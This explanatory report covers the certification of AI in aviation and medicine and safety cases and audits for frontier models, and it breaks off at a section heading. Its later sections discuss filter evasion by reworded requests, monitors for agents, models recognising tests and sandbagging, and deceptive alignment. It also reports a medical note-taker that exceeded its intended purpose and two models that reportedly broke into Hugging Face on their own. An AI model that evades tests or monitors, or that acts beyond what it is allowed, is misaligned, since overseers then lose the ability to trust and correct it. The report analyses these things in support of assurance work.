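In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for AI rules. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation only through aviation's own rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular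 fields of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, but had not been published as of September.

The rules and the standard also depend on each other. The EASA proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, and the committee behind ED-324 hopes that authorities will recognise it as a way to comply. Until both are final, a developer who follows the draft closely may still have to change its evidence later.

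EASA has gone further in its non-binding concept paper. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or facts. The previous version, Issue 02, is already useful to applicants. EASA says there that it may apply the guidance to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records how the agency will handle an unusual question.

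Issue 02 also has examples from air traffic control, including a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb or descend, which could help a controller judge whether two flights will stay apart. Unlike a pilot's warning system, a prediction model on the ground affects many aircraft at once. If it underestimated how fast a lightly loaded airliner climbs, it could make the same mistake about every such flight in the sector.

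For AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, EASA considers whether anyone checks the output. For example, a maintenance company might use software to find cracks in X-ray images of aircraft parts. The software may not need its own qualification if an inspector independently examines every image, but it needs one if the inspector relies on it to clear some of them.

### How the FAA proceeds

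For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree on how the existing requirements apply to the design. The FAA has also studied EASA's ideas. According to Daedalean, its joint research project with the FAA, published in 2022, examined whether the W-shaped process could meet the agency's aims for future certification policy, and included flight tests of a camera-based landing aid. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" systems, whose parameters no longer change, from "learning" ones. Daedalean's detector is a learned system.

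US researchers have looked for methods that don't depend on tracing code. Under one approach, called Overarching Properties, the developer argues that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. This is close to an assurance case. The third argument is the hardest to make for a neural network, because nobody can list everything it does outside the specification. A US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

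Working case by case lets the FAA start before it has written general rules, and an early project can show which rules would be useful. But much of what the agency agrees with one applicant stays confidential, so the next applicant can't easily estimate the cost or copy the solution. EASA's published proposals are better in this respect, although for now EASA also settles matters one project at a time, through its review items.

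### A runway alert with neural networks

On 29 December 2025, ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation regulator, announced a special condition for machine learning in aircraft. A special condition is a requirement that a regulator writes for a design its normal rules don't cover. ANAC issued this one in connection with its approval of a runway-overrun alert made by the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer Embraer. The system contains small neural networks with frozen parameters. It is Level 1, so it warns the pilots but can't operate the brakes.

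At least one machine-learning function has therefore won approval for use in an aircraft, but it is less clear whether EASA has also certified one. In July 2026, EASA approved Embraer's runway alert for the E2 family of airliners. *EASA Certifies Embraer's Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family* (De Vries, 2026) describes a system that continuously compares the remaining runway with the distance the aircraft needs to stop, but does not mention neural networks. It is probably the same design, but ANAC didn't name the aircraft in December, and Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* dates the Brazilian certification for the E2 to 2026.

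The alert was a good choice for a first approval. ANAC reports that Embraer chose the networks because they are fast and accurate and use little memory. They seem to replace a longer calculation of landing performance. If so, engineers can check the networks' outputs against that calculation as often as they like, which they can't do with a camera system because it has no equivalent formula.

The comparison would also show how much margin the alert needs. Suppose 1,500 metres of runway remain and the aircraft needs 1,560 metres to stop. A network that underestimated the distance by 5% would estimate 1,482 metres and give no warning. If engineers have established that the error never exceeds 5%, they can set the alert to sound when the estimate reaches 1,425 metres. Some crews would then get a warning with 70 metres to spare, and pilots would learn to ignore the alert if this happened too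 often.

### Daedalean's longer wait

Daedalean had expected to be first. Its PilotEye system, developed with the US avionics company Avidyne, looks for gliders, birds and other hazards that may not broadcast their position. The FAA and EASA are assessing it at the same time so that each can follow the other's progress. By 2025 it had passed two of four audits, which normally cover the plans, the development, the verification and the finished product, in that order. The third was due to start that summer, so PilotEye still had to pass verification, the stage at which a neural network differs most from ordinary software.

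In an interview published in August 2025, Gouverneur told Scerri that the company was aiming for certification by the end of the year, an ambitious target with two audits to go. News broke the same month that Destinus, a maker of military and civil drones, would buy Daedalean. Destinus completed the purchase on 5 January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs and said that work on civil aviation would continue (Destinus, 2026). ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026) reports that Gouverneur moved to a post overseeing military programmes. Neither company appears to have announced a certificate for PilotEye since.

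The order of approvals isn't surprising, although the sale may have shifted the company's priorities. Dubois had already suggested in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that runway alerts might come first and traffic detection second. Embraer's networks deal with a calculation that engineers understand, whereas PilotEye has to recognise a glider from a few pixels in any weather its operational domain allows.

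Gouverneur describes PilotEye as deterministic, because the same input always produces the same output. Engineers can therefore repeat a test and get the same result, but they can't be sure how the system will respond to a new input, such as a glider at a slightly different angle, until they try it. AOPA's conclusion that the system is "always predictable" doesn't follow from its being deterministic.

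### Whether level C is the right ceiling

The best argument for the ceiling is that it keeps machine learning out of the functions where a shortage of operating hours matters most. At level C, test flights and early service could provide a useful share of the 300,000 hours shown in the last column of the table, but no realistic programme could provide a useful share at level A. Conventional developers make up for the missing hours with traceable code, which a neural network can't offer.

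Certification protects people less well if the hazard assessment is wrong about how the crew will behave. If a pilot keeps looking out of the window, a traffic detector that misses a glider only reduces her safety margin. If she has stopped looking because the detector is usually right, the same miss could kill her, even though the software has not changed and its level C certificate is still valid. The first issue of ED-324 leaves out human factors, so regulators would need another way to find out how pilots behave after a year with the system.

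US guidance for the simplest piston aeroplanes accepts level C software even where a failure could be catastrophic, partly because stricter requirements would make useful safety equipment too expensive. Capping machine learning at level C could therefore allow it in functions on which a private pilot's life depends, while excluding it from the equivalent functions in an airliner.

The ceiling can also block safety improvements, since EASA points out that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't. Existing rules offer a partial solution by letting a less rigorously developed component contribute to a critical function if an independent, more rigorously developed one prevents a catastrophe. For example, conventional software could compare a camera-based landing aid with the aircraft's other navigation equipment and reject its guidance if they disagree. This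 doesn't work for spotting gliders that don't broadcast a signal, because the neural network is used precisely where conventional software can't find them reliably.

A ceiling at level C is reasonable for the first issue of the standard, but a single ceiling for all supervised models is crude. When a small network replaces a known formula, engineers can compare the network with the formula and can sometimes prove limits on its error. They can do neither for a network that recognises aircraft in camera images. When SAE International and EUROCAE revise the standard, they could raise the ceiling first for small networks that replace known formulas.

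## Authorising medical AI

Regulators have authorised far more machine learning for use in hospitals than in cockpits. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices reached 1,614 entries in its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA warns that the list isn't comprehensive, because the agency identifies devices by searching for AI terms in public summaries. The latest decision on the list dates from 29 June, so it omits CXRDetectAI, a chest X-ray tool the agency cleared in July. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that no authorised device uses generative AI or a large language model.

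### Three routes to the US market

A device's risk and novelty determine which route its maker takes:

| Route | When it applies | What the FDA has to conclude | Usual evidence for an AI device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to it | Tests on stored data, sometimes with a reader study |
| De Novo classification | The risk is low or moderate, but no similar device exists | General rules and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Tests on stored data or a clinical study |
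| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | There is reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective | Clinical trials |

Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 of the 1,247 devices then on the FDA's list, or 96%. The maker picks an older device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. For an X-ray triage tool, that usually means running the software on several hundred stored scans, as Neurocareai did with 839. The maker doesn't have to follow patients to see whether the tool helps them.

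A predicate may itself have entered the market by resembling an older device, so small losses in performance could add up. Suppose a predicate detects 95% of collapsed lungs, and reviewers accept a new tool that detects 93% because the test is too small to show the difference. After two more such steps, sensitivity would have fallen to 89%. Reviewers can prevent this by setting a minimum sensitivity for every tool of the same type.

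A successful De Novo application creates a new category of device, and later devices can use the first device as their predicate. ContaCT, software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes, created the category for tools that triage medical images when the FDA authorised it in 2018. Its maker tested it on 300 stored brain scans and showed that specialists heard about blocked arteries sooner. In the same year, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, after a trial with 900 patients in primary care. The difference in evidence makes sense because a doctor still reads every scan that ContaCT processes, while IDx-DR gives a result without a specialist looking at the images.

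Fewer than 1% of AI devices have gone through premarket approval, which requires a maker to show that its own device is safe and effective rather than rely on its resemblance to an older product.

### Why clearance is not certification

The FDA makes the authorisation decision itself, even when it lets an accredited outside reviewer examine a 510(k) application first. For clearance, it compares the product with an older one rather than with a set of named requirements, as a certifier would, so two cleared tools can have quite different miss rates. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency's description of its work as "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness". Reviewers mostly read the maker's test results and don't normally run the software on scans of their own.

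In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI devices should do and document throughout a product's life. Its 67 pages cover risk, data and the user interface, and include examples of paperwork for the agency, according to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). It was still a draft in May 2026, when *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) explained it to manufacturers. The final version is on the "B-list" of an FDA agenda, for guidance that the agency will publish if it has the resources. The FDA has been quicker with predetermined change control plans, in which a maker and the agency agree on future updates in advance. In August 2025 it issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025).

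### One notified body, two sets of EU rules

In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis needs a certificate from a notified body, which examines the software more closely if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as a missed collapsed lung could. The maker must also submit a clinical evaluation, using published studies or its own to argue that the software performs as intended and benefits patients. The maker can rely on evidence from an equivalent device only if it has enough access to that device's data to justify the comparison, so similarity to an existing device helps a newcomer less than it does in the US.

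From 2 August 2028, the notified body will also have to check AI devices against the AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow group falls outside the high-risk rules, such as some low-risk devices that their makers may assess themselves. The 2026 amendments are meant to reduce duplicated work. The European Union confirmed that a maker can build the AI Act's quality requirements into its existing quality management system for devices. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules. Makers will also be able to test AI devices in real-world conditions before approval, with safeguards. The AI Act previously allowed such testing only for stand-alone systems.

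MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, complains that medical devices remain subject to parallel requirements. The European Parliament had proposed applying the AI Act's requirements to these devices through device law alone, but the final compromise made this kind of change for machinery and not for medical devices.

The argument has since moved to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the device laws and move them to the part of the AI Act's list where the Act has only indirect effect. Parliament was due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing bodies, warns that the health committee's version, with exemptions from the AI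 Act and fewer independent checks, could create new risks for patients. Its members sell those checks, but the concern is reasonable because patients would lose protection if the AI Act stopped applying directly, unless device law took over its requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight.

### Two safety cases in England

In England, both the maker and the hospital have to argue that a product is safe, whereas the US and EU routes don't require this of the hospital. Under the standard DCB0129, the maker appoints a clinical safety officer and manages clinical risks from design to delivery. It gives its customers a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, which tracks each hazard from discovery to monitoring. Under DCB0160, the hospital assesses the risks of using the product with its own staff and systems. A maker that has followed the international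 standard ISO 14971 still has to meet DCB0129, because NHS England considers that ISO 14971 doesn't fully cover DCB0129's requirements.

This arrangement suits the X-ray tool well because the maker can't staff the second look and the hospital can't inspect the training data. But as with two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, both safety cases could be complete even if nobody has measured how many patients both checks miss.

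The current versions of the two standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they don't adequately address AI. In 11 focus groups, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep the standards compulsory but thought checks on compliance were too weak. They also identified AI governance and monitoring after installation as gaps. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish its response before revising the standards.

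The law is less strict than some guidance implies. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the work is "legally required". But according to the review, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Recent legislation allows future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

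### What the AI Airlock found

Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, has used its AI Airlock programme since April 2024 to see how its rules work on real AI products. For the second phase, it selected seven of 51 applications, including one for TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), TORTUS's developers tested two safeguards in simulation and then alongside real consultations. A filter that removes invented content worked in both settings. A guardrail against hostile instructions kept TORTUS within its intended purpose in simulation but had no significant effect in live use, because users weren't trying to manipulate TORTUS.

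The MHRA also reports that TORTUS went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails. With them, it still did so in 20%, for instance by influencing a diagnosis when it was meant to record one. This improvement is consistent with the failed guardrail only if something else caused it.

TORTUS had a precision score of 0.989 out of 1 in live use, and workshop participants thought such good results could make clinicians check less carefully. They did not measure this effect, but their prediction agrees with the experiments in which radiologists trusted wrong AI results. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit.

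Participants saw little risk in the individual features of another product, from the weight-loss company Numan. But once the product combined reviewed blood results, a long-term memory and advice tailored to a condition, they thought it looked more like a medical device than a wellness app. A maker that assessed each new feature separately would have missed this change.

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* explains that the companies ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, which would be a serious weakness if all the results were favourable. The finding that a guardrail failed is more credible because the developers had little to gain from reporting it. The findings feed into the work of a national commission that MHRA (2025) launched to advise on a new framework for healthcare AI, with publication due in 2026.

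### The X-ray tool in an English hospital

Suppose the hospital is in England, and the maker has an EU certificate, which Britain also accepts. The intended use is to move adult scans that suggest a collapsed lung to the front of the reading list, provided a radiologist promptly checks the rest. The maker doesn't claim that the software can rule out a collapsed lung. If it did, hospitals might stop having radiologists check the scans the software didn't flag, and the maker would need much stronger evidence.

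The risk file lists the second look as the mitigation for missed collapses, and the maker tests it with a reader study. Ten radiologists each read the same 400 scans twice, several weeks apart. Sixty of the scans show a collapsed lung that the software missed. In one session the radiologists know that the software found nothing on those 60 scans, and in the other they don't.

Suppose they miss 5% of the 60 without that knowledge and 12% with it. The joint miss rate would be 0.3% in the first case and 0.72% in the second, above the 0.5% ceiling. The maker could mix some flagged scans back into the second-look list, without labels, so that the radiologist can't infer the software's verdict. It would then have to repeat the study to show that this worked.

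Assume that it does, and that radiologists again miss 5%. Before using the tool, the hospital tests it on 300 cases of collapsed lung from its own archive. The tool misses 30, or 10%, rather than the 6% that the maker reported. If the true rate were 6%, a result this bad would occur only about one time in 200. The joint miss rate would be 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so the claim that fewer than 0.5% are missed no longer holds.

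Software that detects collapsed lungs may miss a larger share of cases at a hospital than in the maker's test, even if it is working exactly as it did there. Suppose it misses 4% of large collapses and 16% of small ones. One in six collapses in the maker's test was small, so the overall miss rate was 6%. The hospital specialises in lung surgery, which often causes small collapses, so half of its cases are small and its miss rate is 10%. The hospital could send scans taken after surgery straight to a radiologist and use the software for all other scans.

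The hospital would have been better prepared if the maker had disclosed the two miss rates separately. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to tell users about significant residual risks, and in England the safety case report and hazard log are good places to do this. For this tool, the maker should also give the false-alarm rate, exclude portable scanners and warn that an unflagged scan may still show a collapsed lung. The hospital can then include these figures in its own safety case, along with the staffing needed for the second look.

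### Recalls after authorisation

Researchers have used recalls to check whether authorised devices have problems. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices on the FDA's list to its recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these.

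Lee and colleagues found that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate in an earlier study of all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Some devices had many recalls, and 96.6% of all the devices had none in their first year.

Devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had odds of a recall 2.8 times as high as the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures.

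A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or 31 August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were an estimated 1.39 times as likely to face a recall as those with published studies. But the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall, a stronger claim than their interval justifies.

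Even the larger estimate wouldn't show that missing validation causes recalls. A company may have tested a device without publishing the results. A company that skips clinical testing may also be careless elsewhere, in which case a trial alone wouldn't have prevented the recall. Lee and colleagues also counted 14 recalls for physical hazards, which had nothing to do with the AI. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault and acting on it. An X-ray tool that missed 15% of collapsed lungs for years would count as a success in both studies if nobody checked it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, perhaps because they rushed products to market, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or because they had more customers to report problems.

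### A widely used tool that did worse than reported

External validation, in which outsiders test a tool on their own patients, can find failures that never lead to a recall. One example is the sepsis prediction model made by Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although it did not have FDA clearance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

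Epic had reported that its model scored 0.76 to 0.83 at separating patients with sepsis from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. In Michigan it scored 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Choosing another alert threshold would have changed the balance between misses and false alarms, but not the score of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have raised the score.

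The study is strong evidence that the model worked badly in Michigan, but it can't show why. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, so part of the gap may come from what each counted as a case. Michigan's patients may also have been harder to classify, like the patients with small collapses in the invented hospital. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply one definition of sepsis to both sets of records and compare similar patients, which they can't do unless Epic shares its data.

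## Whether general-purpose models and AI agents can be certified

A certificate has to specify a use. Epic's sepsis model had only one, so researchers in Michigan could count how often it failed. The developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, can't list all the uses that customers will find for it. One customer might use it to summarise medical notes and another to write software, and companies also build AI agents on such models.

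*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train large models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover the resulting capabilities afterwards. Different instructions, extra training or a new tool can change how a model behaves, and a firm may update its model without telling the companies that build on it. Some users will also try to misuse the system.

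### The model, the product and the deployment

Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool also sells an assistant that drafts radiology reports and is built on another company's general-purpose model. An assessor could try to certify the model, the assistant or the hospital's use of the assistant. A certificate for the model would have to hold for everything anyone might build on it. A certificate for the assistant could specify the model version, the maker's instructions to the model, the assistant's filters and the tools it can use. A certificate for the hospital's use would also specify the radiologists who check the drafts and the records the assistant can change.

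Many safeguards are part of a product rather than the underlying model. If a company adds a filter that stops its assistant from recommending treatment, another company's app built on the same model doesn't benefit from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from a part. For example, an auditor might clear a company's best-known product while its staff use a riskier version internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when a program chains many of its actions together. The error can also overstate risk, since strong controls can make a model with worrying capabilities fairly safe to use.

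The assistant is therefore much easier to certify than the model. Testers can run it on a few thousand scans, count the drafts with serious errors and compare the result with a set limit, as long as the supplier lets the maker keep the tested version.

### Arguing that the model lacks the capability

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have borrowed the safety case from older industries. One common argument is that the model can't cause the harm in question. For cyberattacks, the team works out how an attacker could use the model, chooses tasks that represent the difficult steps, and shows that the model fails them. If the argument succeeds, the developer doesn't have to rely on filters to prevent that harm.

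Tests for dangerous capabilities have to bring out the best the model can do. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so testers need a version without the usual safeguards, along with good tools and enough time. Even then, they can only report that they didn't find a capability, and a user may find it soon after release by building better software around the model. The test tasks may also be harder than a real attack, so a model could fail them and still be dangerous.

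Inability is easy to confuse with refusal. Lee and colleagues give an example of an argument that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". They support it by saying that the system's training makes it refuse in the scenarios tested. Extra training can remove refusals, so this evidence supports a much weaker claim.

### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

Once a model can do the dangerous tasks, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk low. In Lee and colleagues' version of this argument, the developer claims that the system can't use its dangerous capabilities, that nobody will modify it so that it can, and that nobody will steal its learned parameters. The first claim needs evidence from people who try to get past the system's filters, and the other two need evidence about access and security. A thief could run the model without any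 filters, so good results from testing the filters don't matter if the claim about theft is false.

How well a filter works also depends on the safeguards around it. In the earlier example, a user who reworded a forbidden request 20 times had a 64% chance of success. If the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, that chance falls to 14%. But it rises to 79% for someone who can open ten accounts, so the developer also needs evidence that it can recognise a returning user.

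For agents, the developer may also have to argue that the safeguards would stop the model itself from doing harm. Testers can instruct a model to attempt forbidden actions and count how many a monitor catches. That count is useful only if the test model is at least as good at hiding its actions as the deployed model would be.

### When a model recognises the test

The X-ray software can't tell a test scan from a real one, but recent general-purpose models often recognise when someone is testing them, perhaps because the scenario is too tidy or contains an obvious temptation. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but testers can no longer assume that it will behave the same way in use.

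Suppose an agent recognises nine in ten tests and always behaves well in those, but takes a forbidden action in 2% of the tasks it treats as real. The testers would measure a failure rate of 0.2%, so the agent would pass if the limit were 0.5%. If it treated every task in actual use as real, it would fail in 2% of them, ten times the measured rate. A larger test would make the 0.2% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2%.

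Safety cases that rely on tests of dangerous capabilities or safeguards are weaker if the model can recognise that it is being tested. It could deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave unusually well on a safeguard test. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Bad behaviour is still a warning, although a model may also misbehave because it treats the scenario as a game.

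Testers can copy real tasks more closely, look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test, and compare test results with records from actual use. None of these methods fully solves the problem of models recognising tests, because realistic tests can still contain clues that they are tests, researchers can't reliably read a model's internal state, and records from actual use only exist after people have taken the risk of using the model.

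### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that many safety cases for frontier models begin too late. In their account, a developer typically trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and argues that the model is safe to release because it found none. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want frontier developers likewise to base their safety arguments on decisions made throughout a model's life, from the choice of training data to the model's retirement.

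Feakins and colleagues also criticize how the field builds its arguments. One published safety case attaches test evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Another covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level.

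One worked example starts from the goal that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazardous events: the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. For each, the developer must present evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

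The developer can't remove all the dangerous knowledge about weapons from the training data because there is too much data to check. It therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers, which makes the model refuse more often, and then trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human ratings can also make a model more inclined to flatter users, which the person responsible for the risk may accept.

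This record is more useful than a list of test scores because it shows why the developer added each safeguard. But it omits how often dangerous answers still get through, which matters far more than flattery. For deceptive behaviour, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced measured scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Part of that fall could be false if the model had become better at recognising the tests.

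Their answer to extreme risks is also incomplete. They note that the severity of human extinction seems infinite, and suggest the ALARP rule. But if the harm were infinite, no cost would be grossly disproportionate to it, and the rule would forbid release while any further precaution was possible. Someone would still have to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable.

The central criticism is still right, because developers know what data they used and what they changed when a test went badly, and a safety case that omits this gives reviewers less to check. But careful training doesn't guarantee a particular result the way careful engine design often can, so frontier developers will have to rely on tests more than aircraft engineers do, even if they document everything.

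### Reusable templates and a tender-evaluation system

Lee and colleagues found a similar gap when they reviewed 112 studies related to AI safety cases. At most a tenth linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after release. Their templates explain how to combine types of claim, argument and evidence, and require developers to state thresholds, the quality of the evidence and the changes that would trigger a new check. Lee and colleagues also supply four patterns for capabilities that emerge in testing, tasks with no known right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on several thresholds, respectively.

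Lee and colleagues tried the second pattern on a government system for evaluating tenders. Two officials normally score each bid independently and then settle their differences. In the pilot, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, replaced one of the officials. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so Lee and colleagues compare the new process with the old one and argue that it is at least as safe, fair and reliable. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the pairs with AI 2.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

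The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The two rates differ by less than half a tender in 200. If each tender counted once, sampling error could move the difference by about three percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues also report 95% confidence that inconsistency is below their limit of 5%, but five or six disagreements in 200 tenders wouldn't support that. They may have counted several scores per tender, which would give them more data, but those scores wouldn't be independent. The test is meant to show that the AI pairs are no less consistent than the human pairs, yet the 5% limit would let them pass even if they were much less consistent.

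An AI reviewer can also agree with the official without being fair. If it favoured the same well-known suppliers as the official, it would agree more often but make the process less fair. Lee and colleagues measured fairness but don't report the figures.

The templates address part of the engineers' critique. They require an explicit argument between claim and evidence, and the pattern for systems that change extends the case beyond release. They do less to address how a system is developed, and in the pilot the government couldn't have inspected how OpenAI trained its model. The case study also starts from a comparison with officials instead of a list of hazards. A list might have included a bidder who hides instructions to the AI in a tender document. Two human reviewers don't face that risk, and a test on ordinary synthetic tenders wouldn't reveal it.

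### Outside assessment in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give whoever holds these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

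These rules make it harder for everyone at a company to assume that someone else is checking, but the provider itself assigns the assurance role. The code also calls for outside evaluators to test models, with exceptions, but it doesn't require a notified body to certify those models.

The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

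One incident shows the weakness of relying on companies to report problems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

### Disclosure and audits in US states

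California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, defends disclosure as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good reason not to write a fixed test into law, but a less persuasive reason to leave a company's statements unchecked.

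Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party. The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, also mentions rules on auditors' access and publishing the results. The auditor checks whether the developer complies, so a favourable report wouldn't establish that a particular model is safe.

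In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that these audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Designating and registering auditors is closer to accreditation than to certifying AI. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry group warned that separate state standards would fragment regulation.

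### Graded audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier companies. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and those for the upper two levels are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with the system and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Practices that differ from the documents, and deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
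| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and partial access to the inside of models | Carelessness and selectively reported results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring, and collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
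| AAL-4 | Continuous access, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier companies and says the most advanced should reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests, look for sandbagging and check that they examined the same model that customers use. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or certify AI and could gain from more audits, but the proposal states openly what a cheap audit misses.

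AAL grades measure confidence in the auditor's findings, not the safety of the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. A buyer who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a safety rating, so the grade should never appear without the findings.

### Which of these yields a certificate

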